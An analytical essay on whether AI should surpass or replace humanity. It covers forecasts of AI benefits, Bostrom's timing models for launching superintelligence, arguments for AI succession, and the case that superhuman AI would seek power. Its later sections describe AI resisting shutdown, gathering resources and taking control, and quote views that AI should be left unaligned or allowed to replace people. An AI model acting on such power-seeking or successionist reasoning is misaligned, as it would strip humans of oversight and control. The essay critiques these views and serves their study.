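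Amodei is less confident about poverty, where corruption and weak institutions matter as much as technology. He puts annual income per person at about $2,000 in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. In what he calls a dream scenario, poor economies grow by 20% a year, which he says would bring the region to China's present level in 5 to 10 years. Even with a constant population, such growth would raise $2,000 to only about $5,000 in five years and about $12,400 in ten, so the region would need about ten years to approach China's level. He also sees no strong reason to think AI will inherently help peace and democracy. His case is therefore strongest for medicine and weaker for problems that depend more on people agreeing with one another.

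Resilience's *Altman to humanity* (2026) criticizes the AI industry for relying on what AI will supposedly do instead of what it can do now. That is a fair reason to discount promises from people who sell AI, and Amodei himself admits that AI companies praising AI can sound like propagandists. But the predicted disasters are forecasts too, so someone who ignores all forecasts has no reason to fear superintelligence or to build it.

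### Personal superintelligence

In his letter on personal superintelligence, Zuckerberg accepted that AI might produce great abundance, but thought it would matter more that people had AI of their own to help them create things and be better friends. By contrast, he said, others in the industry want to direct superintelligence centrally towards automating all valuable work, after which humanity would live on a dole of its output.

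Altman shares part of this hope. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he proposed first solving alignment, then making superintelligence cheap and widely available without letting any person, company or country hold too much of it. He still opposed a single system in October 2026, judging by the title of *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026).

Spreading the technology would make it harder for one owner to rule everyone else, but it would not ensure that each user stays in charge of their own system. If an assistant's advice on money, health and work were better than its user's own judgement, the user would do well to follow it nearly every time, and after some years might be unable to tell when not to. Wide distribution would also give the same capability to people who want to do harm, so the proposal needs limits on use. Altman accepts this and wants society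 to set them.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

LeCun, who argued in 2019 that machines have no drive to dominate, also co-wrote *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026), which proposes making surpassing people the explicit aim of the field. The paper argues that AGI is a poor target because human intelligence is not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best chess player in history, but programs that are not especially hard to write beat him easily. He is good at chess only in comparison with other people. Researchers who aim to match humans will therefore copy human limits.

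Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, is AI that can adapt to outperform people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns a new skill, since nobody can write a test for every skill. They expect specialists to do best, because a system that has to cover everything spreads its finite resources thinly, and because training on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. They conclude that tasks as different as working out how proteins fold and doing the laundry should go to separate systems.

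Hassabis had already objected to the premise in December 2025, arguing that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems. Hassabis uses "general" to describe what a brain could do in principle, while Goldfeder and colleagues use it to describe what a brain does in practice, and neither meaning gives a reason to stop at human level.

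The proposal is more ambitious than its praise of specialists suggests. "Any task humans can do" includes persuading voters, running a company and designing AI. A system that could learn all of these and do them better than people would come close to a superintelligence, even if it consisted of many specialized parts. The proposal's only goal is to outperform people, and it does not specify what counts as useful, who decides that, or how people would control such a system.

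### The cost of waiting

If AI could deliver even some of these benefits, delaying it would make people wait longer for them. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) expected a superintelligence to speed up progress in every other technology and listed the elimination of ageing and disease among the likely results. He also thought that if superintelligence is possible, someone will probably build it eventually, so humanity will have to take the risk at some point.

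This led Bostrom to conclude that the best course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He feared that people would use advanced nanotechnology in war or terrorism, and thought a superintelligence could protect them from it. If each technology carried a 10% chance of catastrophe, developing nanotechnology first would expose humanity to both dangers, for a total risk of 19%. If superintelligence came first and removed the danger from nanotechnology, the total would be 10%.

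Care usually takes time, so the advice to be careful conflicts with the advice to hurry. If a slower approach cut the risk from superintelligence to 1%, the total risk with nanotechnology first would be 10.9%, and hurrying would lose most of its advantage.

The conflict is easier to see in numbers. About 60 million people die each year out of some 8.2 billion, or 0.73%. Suppose that superintelligence would prevent a fraction *f* of these deaths but might also kill everyone. Waiting a year then costs 60 million × *f* lives. If a year of safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe by *d*, waiting saves 8.2 billion × *d* lives on average. For people now alive, the delay is worth it when

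*d* > 0.73% × *f*

If the technology would prevent every death, a year's delay saves lives overall only if it cuts the risk by more than 0.73 percentage points, for example from 10% to below 9.27%. If it would prevent a tenth of deaths, a cut of 0.07 points is enough. Slow delivery of the cures makes little difference, because starting a year late delays every step that follows by a year. The formula slightly overstates the lives lost by waiting, because it ignores the chance that the technology kills everyone. Correcting for this lowers the threshold by about a fifth if the risk is 20%.

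Counting years of life instead of lives can change the threshold a lot. Most people who die in a given year are old. If a cure gave each of them 10 more years, while a catastrophe took 40 from the average person, the threshold would fall to a quarter of what it was. If the technology stopped ageing, the threshold would return to about 0.73 points, because an old person who died waiting for it would lose as many future years as a young person killed in the catastrophe.

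Counting future generations lowers the threshold much further, because extinction would prevent them from existing, while a short delay would not. The last row of the table covers the case where 80 billion people would live after us if we avoided extinction, and each counts as much as someone alive today.

| What counts | Every death preventable (*f* = 1) | Half (*f* = 0.5) | A tenth (*f* = 0.1) |
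|---|---|---|---|
| Lives of people now alive | 0.73 points | 0.37 | 0.07 |
| Years of life, if a cure adds 10 years | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Lives, including 80 billion future people | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

Each figure is the smallest cut in the risk that justifies a year's delay. Whether a year of work would achieve that cut depends heavily on the size of the initial risk. In the first row, where every death is preventable, someone who puts the risk at 1% should wait only if a year would remove nearly three quarters of it, while someone who puts it at 20% should wait if a year would remove about 3% of it. So two people who agree on the benefits and the value of a life can still disagree about waiting.

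### Bostrom's timing model

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) extends this kind of calculation over many years. Bostrom rejects the comparison of building superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it instead to risky heart surgery. The patient may die during the operation, but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe either.

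Bostrom's first model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People have an average of 40 years left to live. He calculates that they would have about 1,400 years left if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. Launching raises life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk of extinction below 97%.

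That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average person's remaining life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%. If people lived to 150, as Amodei guesses, someone of about 30 would have 120 years left and the limit would be 67%. Even these limits are calculated as if each added year were worth as much as the last, and Bostrom notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left.

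The second model allows for waiting. It has four quantities: the yearly death rate before superintelligence (*m*₀ = 1/40) and after it (*m*₁ = 1/1,400), the risk if the launch happened today (*p*₀), and the rate at which safety work shrinks that risk (*r*). A later launch has a better chance of going well, but fewer people live to see it. Expected years of life are highest if the launch comes after a wait of

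*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, among others:

| Yearly fall in risk | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
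| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

In the model, the best wait before launch is longest when the risk is high and falls at a moderate pace. If the risk falls very fast, the safety work is soon done. If it hardly falls, waiting achieves little, so the best choice is to launch immediately even at a 50% risk when safety work removes only 1% of the risk each year.

However, the table overstates the harm of waiting. To produce a life expectancy of 40 years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year from the start. The real figure is 0.73%, because most deaths come late in life and much of the world's population is young. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, putting 0.73% into his formula raises the best wait from 8 months to nearly 12 years. That is too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait is still years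 rather than months. If the risk starts at 5% and falls at the same rate, the formula still favours launching at once.

Bostrom's refinements show that the results at high risk also depend on personal preferences. If the risk is 50% and safety work achieves nothing, launching now is best in the basic model. If people also care 3% less about each year than about the year before, it is best never to launch. If, in addition, life after superintelligence is twice as good as life today, launching now is best again.

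A third version of the model assumes that safety research will speed up once a system with AGI capabilities exists, because researchers can then test the system itself and use it to help them. In this version, most of the gains come within the first year or so, which is therefore the best time to pause. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

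This assumes that a company can hold a finished system safely while it waits. Competition makes that hard, and Bostrom himself notes that the leading developers are only a few months apart. A company might also use the system internally to design its successor, in which case the danger could begin before the launch.

Jack Clark (2026) headed his discussion of the paper in *Import AI 445* with the claim that superintelligence could save and extend lives, "so we should go for it". Bostrom is more cautious. He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, though he also lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as pushing the work into secret military programmes or becoming permanent. He leaves out future generations. He notes that when they are counted, his earlier work found that even very long delays can in theory be worthwhile if they lower the risk of extinction.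 The case for haste also weakens if people can live longer without superintelligence, through ordinary medicine or narrower AI. Bostrom says that effective treatments for ageing could postpone the best launch date considerably, but he does not estimate how likely they are to arrive before superintelligence.

### Who chooses, and who stays in control

The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to have the operation, while a company that launches a superintelligence decides for everyone, including people who would refuse. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests differ. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose from an early launch than someone who is young and comfortable, and may have no chance of surviving a long wait. Bostrom models what is best for the average person, which may be wrong for billions of individuals.

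Developers' intention to surpass people explains why they build AI, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept the risk. Developers can reply that nobody held a vote on the steam engine or the internet either, and that people dying of diseases AI might cure also have an interest in the decision. Both points are true, but a steam engine that exploded killed only the people near it, while AI that surpasses people could endanger everyone on earth.

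The comparison with cranes has a similar gap. A crane is stronger than any builder, but the builder decides where the load goes. The usefulness of such machines is a good argument for AI that outperforms people, but it does not ensure that people will keep directing that AI. Altman's plan in *The Gentle Singularity* addresses this by putting alignment first and wide access second. In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised Altman for sharing his thoughts but accused him of trying to convince readers that everything will be fine when, by default, it will not be. Altman did name alignment as a problem, but he gave no method for solving it and did not say what should happen if capabilities arrive before a solution.

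Sam Altman, who called OpenAI a superintelligence research company, now thinks AI should surpass people only up to a point. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that, in a podcast released on December 6, 2026, he argued that governments will need to limit how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. "Things that we can't understand may also be harder for us to control," he said. He was not highly confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, a conclusion he found hard to accept as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". Limits might, however, suit a company that is already near the front.

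In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and believes people can make the risk very small with the right choices.

This is a good reply to anyone who treats the chance of disaster as fixed, but a poor argument for speed. If care reduces the risk, taking time for it is worthwhile, and *d* in the one-year calculation goes up. Amodei partly accepts this, since he wants the industry to slow down, but he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable".

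His reply also depends on other companies making the right choices. Even if Anthropic trains its models carefully, a careless competitor could still cause a catastrophe. Amodei's solution is a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers until other companies copy them. He reports that rivals have become much more interested in a practice after a few job candidates told them they had chosen Anthropic because of it. That might work for practices that are easy to copy. But a company that holds back a finished model can lose its lead, and a rival may choose to take the lead instead of following the example. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but its decision would not bind anyone else.

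## The view that AI should succeed humanity

Amodei and Altman want powerful AI because of what it could do for people. By their standard, it would be a failure if no people were left to benefit from it. A smaller group sees AI as humanity's heir. They think the future could go well after *succession*, in which AI takes humanity's place as the leading form of intelligence, even if no people remain.

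Vox defines people who hold this view as those who think it wrong to hold AI back or even to align it with human values, and who would hand AI the world "even if that means we go extinct" (quoted in Torres, 2026, *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*). But some who welcome succession expect people to live on after AI takes over, while others would accept AI replacing people altogether.

### Moravec's mind children

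The best-known image of this view, machines as humanity's children, comes from *Mind Children* (1988) by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. Moravec thought that intelligent machines would work for people for a time and then seek their own fortunes, while "we, their aged parents, silently fade away". People pass on culture as well as genes, and he expected machines eventually to carry culture forward without human bodies. He compared this to the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith's theory that life began as clay crystals and that the carbon molecules that first served the crystals later displaced them.

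Moravec believed that humanity need lose little if machines succeeded it. The machines could remember almost everything about their makers, and people could join them by moving their minds into computers. He imagined a robot surgeon that scans a patient's brain layer by layer and replaces each layer with a simulation until the skull is empty. He held that a person is a pattern, so the patient survives if the pattern does. Anyone who thinks the simulation is only a copy will conclude that the surgeon has killed the patient.

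In *Robot* (1999), Moravec imagined that humanity would first have a comfortable retirement, funded by taxes on fully automated companies. He still thought people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

### Sutton's four premises

Richard Sutton, of the University of Alberta, won the Turing Award for his pioneering work on reinforcement learning. He took up Moravec's idea in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", which urged people to prepare for succession instead of resisting it. At a Toronto conference that year, according to Rifat, in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued that giving advanced AI autonomy may be desirable and even necessary. In 2025 he set out the argument for the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in four steps:

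1. No government or organization speaks for humanity, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession is inevitable, whether to AI or to people who have augmented themselves with it.

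Premise 1 is true but isn't enough to support his conclusion. In 1987, countries that disagreed about much else agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A similar agreement on AI would be harder to reach because AI is far more profitable, but it would not require a world government.

Developers may be able to build superintelligence even if premise 2 is false, since they have already built very capable systems without understanding how they work. That makes superintelligence more likely but weakens one of Sutton's reasons for welcoming it. He told Patel that people will understand the intelligence they design, whereas they have children without understanding intelligence.

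Premise 3 fits what the companies say they are building. Premise 4 holds well between species, since people decide what happens to chimpanzees, but less well among people. The physicists who built the atomic bomb did not decide where to drop it, and few heads of state are the most intelligent person in their country. Sutton could answer that superintelligence would differ from people as much as one species differs from another. That answer is plausible enough to make succession a serious possibility, but it does not justify his claim that all four steps are "sure to happen".

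### From "will" to "should"

Even if AI will certainly gain power, it does not follow that people should welcome it. Everyone will die, and few people conclude that they should look forward to it. The abstract of a talk by Sutton, *The future of AI*, makes the leap in a single sentence. It describes AI as the inevitable next step in the development of the universe, "in which case it should be embraced". To get from the prediction to the advice, Sutton needs a premise about value, such as:

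5. A world in which the most intelligent beings hold power is better than one in which people keep it.

Inevitability hardly matters to someone who accepts this premise, because they should want succession even if people could easily prevent it. For those who reject it, inevitability is a reason to prepare for succession, and perhaps to make it less bad, but not to celebrate it. Patel took this second position in the interview. He accepted all four of Sutton's premises but still wanted to know what the AI would be like, and pointed out that nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were human.

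Sutton supports something like premise 5 in two ways. He thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", so he is open to change. He also asks people to take the point of view of the universe, from which designed intelligence is the fourth great stage, after stars, planets and life.

Dissatisfaction with the present is a reason to want some changes but not others. Patel compared Sutton's position to that of a Russian under the tsar who wants change but should still ask what kind before joining a revolution. The start of a new stage of the universe can be an enormous event without being good for anyone. Premise 5 also assumes that intelligence brings good aims, but Pinker's distinction between intelligence and goals counts against that.

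### Page, Musk and the charge of speciesism

The most famous argument about succession was between Elon Musk and Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, at Musk's 44th birthday party in California's Napa Valley in July 2015. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) describes the party. According to IBTimes UK's summary of that account, *Larry Page Accused Elon Musk Of Being A 'Specieist'*, Page accused Musk of preferring humans to the digital life forms of the future.

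Musk gave a harsher version under oath in April 2026, during his lawsuit against OpenAI. According to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, he testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page said this "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". Musk told the jury that OpenAI existed because of Page's insult.

Musk was suing OpenAI for betraying its founding mission, so he had a motive to tell a dramatic story about its founding. Accounts also disagree about the date of the argument. Fortune (2023), drawing on Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, places it at a birthday party in 2013. But the physicist Max Tegmark, who was at the 2015 party, also reported the insult in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page said that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in evolution, and that things would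 almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free. That is an optimistic view, unlike the indifference to human extinction that Musk attributed to Page, so the evidence for the insult is much better than the evidence for the remark about extinction.

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous in *Animal Liberation* (1975). The word means a bias towards one's own species, which Singer compares to racism. He argues that a pig's pain matters as much as similar pain in a person, however clever either is. By the same reasoning, if a digital mind can feel pain, people should not dismiss that pain just because the mind runs on silicon.

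However, Singer's argument gives people no reason to let a mind replace them because it is more intelligent. He denies that greater intelligence entitles one being to use another, and this applies to a superintelligence using people just as it applies to people using pigs. It would be fair to accuse someone who tortured conscious machines for fun of speciesism, but Musk, by his own account, objected only to human extinction.

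The philosopher Bernard Williams defended partiality towards human beings in "The Human Prejudice" (2006). He argued that things matter only to someone, so the universe has no point of view from which people could turn out to be unimportant. He imagined wise and fair-minded aliens who study humanity and conclude that the world would be better without it. Williams thought the right question to ask a person who agreed with them was "Which side are you on?"

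Singer replied that racists ask the same question of people who refuse to side with their own race. He is right that loyalty cannot excuse everything. But a person who resists Williams's aliens is not trying to dominate them or take anything from them. Justifying that resistance requires only a right to refuse removal, which is much easier to defend than a right to put humans first in everything.

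### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, accepts that most possible AI systems would be bad successors to humanity. He uses "worthy successor" to mean an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. The page for his interview *A State-Space of Positive Posthuman Futures* describes its series as a search for intelligences that "deserve to steer the future beyond humanity".

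Faggella requires the successor to be conscious and *autopoietic*, which means that it keeps creating and extending itself and so discovers new abilities and new kinds of value. He calls the full range of a living thing's powers "potentia" and wants it to keep growing. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, reads him as saying that people have a duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro used to believe that AI would succeed humanity and still finds the arguments compelling, but now rejects them.

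The requirement that AI successors be conscious responds to a serious objection, which is that they might replace humanity without feeling anything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described a future full of technological marvels but without conscious beings, and called it a "Disneyland without children". Such successors might fill the galaxy with factories and telescopes, but nothing would be good or bad for them, and on most views of value, everything valuable would be lost.

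Nobody has a reliable test for consciousness in machines. A model that has learned from human writing can describe grief convincingly whether or not it feels any. Some defenders of succession reply that anything that does what a brain does must be conscious. Philosophers take this position seriously, but a superintelligence may do what people do by very different means. People who live alongside a machine that they wrongly think is conscious can later discover and correct the mistake, but they can't if it has replaced them.

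Faggella's second trait could undermine the first. A system that keeps remaking itself could remove whatever made it worthy, including its capacity to feel, if that made it more efficient. People would have to judge what the successor will become as well as what it is when they step aside.

The possibility of a worthy successor does not by itself justify replacing people. In "Sharing the World with Digital Minds" (2021), Carl Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds that benefit far more than people do from the same resources. With 99.99% of all resources, those minds would be almost as well off as with everything, and in a vastly richer economy the remaining 0.01% might support all people in comfort. So even someone who values digital minds enormously has hardly any reason to want humanity gone.

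### Children, changing values and consent

Like Moravec, Sutton compares AI systems to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which he asked whether parents would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When the essayist asked whether he would be at peace with AI deciding to wipe out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA."

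A child has a right to live and cannot endanger everyone on earth, so parents do not want an off button. Children also grow up with their parents' language and institutions, and inherit much the same capacity for sympathy. They usually take over as their parents grow old, and killing parents to inherit sooner is murder. Musk drew a different lesson from comparing AI to a child. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), he said in court that nobody can control a very smart child who has grown up, but that parents can instill honesty and integrity first. That is an argument for alignment, which successionists, as Vox uses the term, reject.

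Sutton answers that values have always changed. He told Patel that children will keep developing values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents. The economist Robin Hanson similarly argues that much fear of AI is really fear of the future, because our distant human descendants would shock us too. A medieval bishop would be appalled by modern Europe, but few Europeans today think his objections should have prevented the changes.

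This is a good reply to anyone who wants AI to preserve the values of 2026 forever, but a weaker argument that every change in values is acceptable. People who campaigned against slavery appealed to suffering and fairness, which their opponents could understand even when they refused to listen. An AI's values could change for reasons that have nothing to do with anyone's welfare. Past generations could not prevent their descendants from disagreeing with them, but they did have descendants, and a humanity succeeded by AI might not.

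Most people have never agreed to let AI succeed humanity. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 Americans, in which 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The questions were about futures in which people survive, so replacement would presumably be even less popular.

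Sutton replies that most people already have no say over who controls nuclear weapons, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future go one's own way. But people have grounds to object to having no say over nuclear weapons too, and a developer who builds humanity's replacement also insists on one future for everyone. Sutton himself told Patel that change should be voluntary. Taken strictly, this rules out almost every route to replacement, because even if nearly everyone chose to have no children and leave the world to machines, they could not make that choice for those who refused.

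### How many people hold the view

No good figures exist, but people who know the AI industry think that few of its members want AI to replace humanity. Teslo (2026) writes in *Handing over humanity* that the position does not seem common, but recalls people who said it would be acceptable for everyone to disappear if something better took humanity's place. Shapiro describes the group as growing but still small. At a symposium he had organized, Faggella told a speaker who defended AI as a mere tool that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree.

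Many more people support *handover*, in which humanity survives but lets AI direct its future. Teslo estimates that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports it (cited in Connor Williams, *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, 2026). Many supporters favour handover because they want people to survive.

*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that some Anthropic employees think humanity should, in many cases, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports that Amodei rejected the idea that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI and said AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Connor Williams doubts Amodei's denial, but those doubts concern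 handover and, even if right, do not make Amodei a successionist.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, says the industry has a "silent consensus" that machines will replace humans as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he says people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. If he is right, much of the industry accepts something like Sutton's prediction without sharing Sutton's enthusiasm for it.

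Torres (2025) objects in *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* that the word "successionism" hides a larger group who want technologically transformed humans to supplant the present species. Torres's example is the investor Peter Thiel, who hesitated when an interviewer asked whether the human race should endure, then said yes and added that he wanted technology to transform people radically and make them immortal. Whether that would be survival or replacement depends on how much a person can change and still be the same person, which is also the question in Moravec's surgeon example.

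Musk's own position has become less clear. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands control to the main system. In *Would the Singularity Foment War?*, Torres (2026) quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. Musk does not say in the post what should happen to people afterwards.

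## The view that surpassing people is itself the danger

Sutton and Faggella welcome a future in which AI holds the power that people hold now. Others think that future is likely if companies keep developing AI, and that bringing it about would be the worst mistake humanity ever made. They think AI that outperforms people at everything would probably take over, and people might not survive.

Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, thought that machines would soon outstrip people once they began to think, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (c. 1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, he said that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), where a nation has destroyed its machines for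 fear that they would evolve to dominate people. Turing may also have been teasing his listeners. According to *Irony with a Point*, a study of his views, he had in mind intellectuals who were afraid of losing their jobs.

Turing did not explain why a clever machine that never dies would want control, or why people would be unable to stay in control. Later writers have tried to explain both.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether people can stay in control of machines more intelligent than themselves. He calls this the "gorilla problem" because gorillas, though much stronger than people, now depend for their survival on what people decide to do with forests.

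The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) examines the same comparison, using chimpanzees, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and calls it suggestive but "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice, so an advantage in intelligence does not always bring power. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas developers choose how to train AI.

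Some researchers expect developers to waste that advantage. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The Problem* (2024) states that if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, make the case for a general audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

The institute first argues that AI progress will not stop at human level. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Developers can add more chips to a computer, while the width of the birth canal limited the size of the human brain. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go from scratch, without studying human games, and could outplay every human after three days. Go is a favourable example, because a program can play itself millions of times and the winner is always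 clear. Progress may be slower where results are harder to score, but that is no reason for it to stop at the level of the best people.

### Why intelligence would not bring good goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Carlsmith gives the example of a chess program whose goal is to lose. If developers make it more intelligent, it gets better at losing. It does not conclude that it should win, or give up chess to fight poverty, even if it learns exactly what people mean by "good".

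Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls such scenarios highly unrealistic because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Classical decision theory separates them by definition, using one set of variables for what an agent knows and another for what it wants, but they may not be so separate in real minds.

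This objection is fair if the paperclip example is meant as a forecast. The orthogonality thesis is only about what is possible, and Carlsmith accepts that intelligence and certain goals could still go together in practice. For example, a model trained on human writing learns a great deal about human values. But the case for danger requires only that intelligence does not guarantee good values, which is hard to deny given how many atrocities intelligent people have planned.

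Kaplan objected that a machine has no goals of its own and would wait for input. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives a good reason to think this offers little protection. Language models are not very goal-directed by themselves, but developers can build them into *agents*, systems that take an objective as input from a user, plan how to achieve it and carry out the plan. Agents can replace human labour, so companies have a strong reason to build them.

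### Why many goals could lead to power-seeking

A robot sent to fetch coffee cannot do so if someone switches it off. Russell uses this example to show that a machine can have a reason to stay on without any instinct for survival. Bostrom generalized the point, building on work by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. He argues that some intermediate goals would help an agent "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them, which he calls instrumental convergence. These goals include staying in operation, gaining resources, keeping their present goals, becoming more capable and developing better technology.

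OpenAI saw a simple case of AI learning to take resources when it trained players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but the hiders learned to take the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them. Carlsmith notes that nobody had tried to discourage this behaviour, so the experiment shows that training can produce a habit of taking resources, but not that the habit is hard to prevent.

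A simple calculation shows why the thesis is plausible. Suppose a system ranks ten outcomes at random. If it lets people switch it off, it gets one of them, and if it stays on, it can bring about any of the other nine. There is a 90% chance that the top-ranked outcome is among those nine, so the system will usually prefer to stay on. If staying on keeps 999 outcomes open instead of nine, the chance rises to 99.9%.

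Developers do not choose goals at random, however, and they can train a system to accept being switched off. Tarsney proves more general results about agents whose goals are unknown, and finds "at least an element of truth" in the idea that such agents tend to seek power. But it is often impossible to say which option gives an agent more power without knowing what it wants, since a laboratory and a shipping fleet, for example, are useful for different things. The prediction that an agent will seek power is more reliable when it has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of a superintelligence than that of an ordinary assistant.

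Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no chance of getting caught, because Thorstad also cares about fairness, the law and other people's welfare. To establish the danger, one must show that AI is likely to seek so much power that it permanently disempowers humanity, not just that it would seek some. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly objects that, although staying switched on may help an AI achieve many goals, it takes further strong premises to conclude that people would be catastrophically unable to stop it.

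Carlsmith replies that people seek little power partly because it is hard to get. Hardly anyone devotes their life to starting a billion-dollar company, but most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. A superintelligence might find power that easy to take. The point about opportunity is good, but picking up a cheque harms nobody. Someone who would pick it up might still refuse to steal it from a hospital, and a superintelligence with decent values might likewise refuse to take power by harming people. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether developers can give it such values.

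Carlsmith points out that AI would not need to hate people to harm them, since people might threaten its objectives or compete with it for resources. It would not need to be conscious either. A chess program takes its opponent's queen without anger, and probably without feeling anything. Similarly, a system that scores possible plans might give a higher score to plans in which nobody can switch it off.

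### Why training might install the wrong goal

Developers train large AI models by rewarding behaviour that they can measure, and this can go wrong in two ways.

Developers may reward the wrong thing, as OpenAI did with its boat-racing program. Thorstad quotes a much worse case that Russell imagined, in which people ask a superintelligence to cure cancer as fast as possible and it gives everyone on earth tumours so that it can test millions of drugs at once.

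Developers may also reward the right thing and still produce an agent with the wrong goal. Researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it also learned to value collecting keys. When they put it in a place with many keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. This problem is harder to catch because an agent with the wrong goal can behave as intended until its situation changes.

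Yudkowsky and Soares compare training with evolution. Natural selection favoured human ancestors who liked sweet food, because it provided energy they needed to survive and reproduce. Their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy. Few observers of early humans would have predicted that. They argue that training will likewise give AI strange preferences that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence could satisfy those preferences better without people around.

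Carlsmith points out a weakness in the comparison with evolution. Developers can look for unwanted behaviour and train against it, whereas evolution involved no such effort. Training that strongly penalizes visible attempts to gain power might help a lot.

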